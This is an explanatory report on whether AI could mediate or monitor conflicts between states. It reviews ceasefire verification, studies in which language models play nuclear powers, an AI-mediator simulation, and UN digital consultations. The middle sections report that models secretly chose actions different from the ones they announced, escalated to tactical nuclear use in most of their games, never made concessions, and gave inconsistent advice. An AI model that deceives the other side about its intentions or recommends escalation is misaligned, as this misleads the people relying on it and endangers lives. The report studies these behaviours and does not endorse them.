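Waiting for a second report helps more than checking in this example, and it needs no technology. But it lets a side that wants to cheat attack for a day without a response. The calculation also treats each day's error as independent of the others. The two-day rule works much less well if false reports cluster, as they would if a sensor broke or a map showed the ceasefire line in the wrong place.

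The example also assumes that there are no real violations, so the checker can only help. A checker that dismisses genuine reports weakens deterrence. Suppose a side gains 3 from a raid and loses 4 if the other side retaliates. The threat then deters the raid only if the chance of retaliation is above 75%. A checker that wrongly dismisses 30% of genuine reports lowers that chance to 70%, and raiding becomes worthwhile. A designer therefore can't judge the checker only by how many false alarms it removes.

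Each side also has reason to deceive the checker. Meirowitz and colleagues mention that the Soviet Union flew jets with fake missiles in parades, and that Serbians put cardboard tanks in their towns during NATO's air strikes. Software that reads satellite images could mistake such decoys for real weapons. Combining the images with heat readings, sound and reports from people on the ground would make deception harder, but both armies would have to let the sensors and inspectors in.

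Outside monitors have helped states check each other's conduct before, which can prevent a war that starts by mistake but can't stop a government that has decided to fight. After Egypt and Israel agreed in 1975 to separate their forces further, American civilians ran electronic sensors around two mountain passes in the Sinai and reported what they detected to both sides. In eastern Ukraine, monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe used drones and cameras and published daily reports of violations for years, but Russia still launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

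### How language models behave in simulated crises

Researchers have tested language models in international crises mostly by having them play or advise governments. A model that plays a state has a side to defend, unlike a mediator, so these studies don't show how often an AI mediator would make a crisis worse. The studies are still relevant because governments might ask such models whether to accept a mediator's proposal, and because the results show how consistently a model judges the same crisis.

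The best-known early study, by Rivera and colleagues (2024), put five models in charge of invented countries. As *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, each crisis lasted 14 simulated days, and the models chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a war. All five were prone to sudden escalation, which in rare cases included using nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old.

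In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total, two models led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what they would do, and then secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

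| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When they backed down, they only used less force. Threats made the opponent escalate more often than they made it comply.

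GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This could matter to a mediator, because a threat to quit also sets a deadline. Kofi Annan's warning that he wouldn't stay forever seems to have made the parties in Kenya more serious about the talks, but a government advised by a model like this one might respond to such a warning by attacking before time ran out. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features.

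The simulation also included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one and only that model's side knew. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars happened this way, although it had already chosen extreme actions. An intermediary with access to that side's command records could in principle have told the other side that the action was not the one ordered. But the other side would have had to believe it within minutes, and few governments would open such records to anyone.

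*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use with a simpler test. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models chose from a short list of actions to recommend for a named country. They answered each version of a question five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. They chose to use the weapons in under 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

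The two studies' results differ less than they seem to, because Payne counts games and Jensen and colleagues count single answers. A 2% chance at each decision compounds to about 28% over 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games. The rest of the gap may come from the models used, or from Payne's setting, in which a hostile opponent responded every turn and every game ended with a winner. Neither study compares its models with people who faced the same scenarios, so we can't tell from these rates whether human leaders would be more careful.

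The models' inconsistency is the more worrying result for a mediator. All five runs of an escalation question gave the same answer only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A mediator this inconsistent could call a border incident an attack in one run and an accident in the next. Running the model several times would expose the disagreement but wouldn't show which answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

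The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. The eight models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this isn't necessarily bias, since countries have different nuclear policies, which the models often referred to. An AI mediator would still have to distinguish between using a country's stated policy as evidence and assuming the worst of one side.

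*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested whether the language in which a model reasons affects its restraint. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Two governments that consulted the same model in different languages could therefore receive different advice about the same crisis.

The format of a question can also hide a model's willingness to compromise. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "none of the above" as an extra option. In the arms-control scenarios, where the original choice was only whether to cooperate, models chose the new option in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed conditional cooperation. Mediators work with conditional offers, so a test that leaves out such offers may understate how useful models are in negotiations.

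### A simulation with an AI mediator

*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the question by adding an AI mediator to simulated disputes, including international ones. The researchers' software searched the web for real conflicts and turned them into 40 scenarios, five in each of eight areas. They kept only scenarios in which three attempts without a mediator had all ended in an impasse. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the parties, and a different model mediated in each of eight versions of the test. The mediator saw the public conversation but not the parties' private aims, and it couldn't meet privately with any party.

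DeepSeek-V3.2 also scored how far the parties agreed at the end, from 0 to 1. Yun and colleagues then measured how much of the remaining disagreement the mediator removed:

consensus gain = (score with mediator − score without) / (1 − score without)

For example, if the parties reach 0.4 without a mediator and 0.55 with one, the gain is 0.15/0.6, or 25%. In the international disputes, the average gain was 22%, with a range of 13% to 34% across the eight mediators. In simple transactions, such as sales, the average was 41%. Results from simple transactions may therefore overstate how well the same model would mediate between governments.

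Frequent intervention didn't help by itself. The two models that responded fastest when agreement dropped were among the least successful overall. Every mediator did worse when the parties competed hard than when they had no set style. Results also declined as the parties' assigned cultures moved further from American norms. Both conditions are common in disputes between states.

These figures are weak evidence about real crises. Each mediator faced only five international conflicts, repeated under different conditions. Keeping only scenarios that had failed three times may also overstate how much the mediators helped, because some of those talks might have gone better on a fourth attempt without a mediator. The mediators included smaller models such as GPT-5.4-mini, and stronger ones might do better. Most importantly, the simulated governments had no armies to use and no agreement to keep.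 The test measures whether their statements moved closer together, and it can't show whether a mediator would have prevented a war.

### What happens in real peace processes

Peace mediators already use software of this kind, but mainly to learn what people think. In 2020 the United Nations consulted several hundred Yemenis at once through an online platform, and it held similar digital dialogues with Libyans. Participants typed answers to an envoy's questions, and the software grouped the answers and estimated which ones had broad support. The envoys heard from people who would never be invited to the negotiations, though only from those with an internet connection and enough trust to answer. Both conflicts were civil wars with foreign involvement, and human envoys still ran the talks.

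Language models can extend this work to documents. An envoy's staff could use one to compare two governments' drafts line by line, find how earlier treaties dealt with a similar clause, or write several versions of a disputed paragraph. A model can also quickly translate and summarise statements, news and intercepted rumours, helping a small team follow a war across several languages. A person can check the result of each task before either government sees it.

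No government appears to have announced using an AI system to mediate a dispute with another state. Such talks are often secret, so a small trial could have gone unreported. But there is no public case from which to judge whether governments would tell a program the truth or accept its proposals.

### What a program could do, and what still needs a state

The most feasible roles are narrow ones in which an error is easy to correct. A program could keep an agreed record of offers, draft texts, and check ceasefire reports against sensors that both sides have inspected. It could also use secret data from both sides to answer a limited technical question, such as whether two navies' planned exercises overlap, and then delete the data. Both governments would have to accept who built and controls the system, and rivals may accept nothing more complicated than a short program that both can read.

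Proposing terms is harder. A language model could suggest trades involving a border, water rights and prisoner releases that tired negotiators had missed. But Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that it should produce several options for a human envoy, since its answer may change from one run to the next. The envoy would also have to judge what each government can persuade its army and public to accept, which may not appear in any document.

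Payments, penalties and troops need a state or a group of states, so a program alone couldn't replace the penalty in the earlier example. Each side could deposit something worth more than 5 in a third country, and a program could award an attacker's deposit to its victim. This would close the gap between the two sides if both believed in the arrangement. But the program would have to decide who attacked first from evidence that both sides have reason to fake, and a government would still have to hold the deposits and hand them over despite pressure from the loser. The software could make that government's decision faster and more predictable, but it couldn't enforce it.
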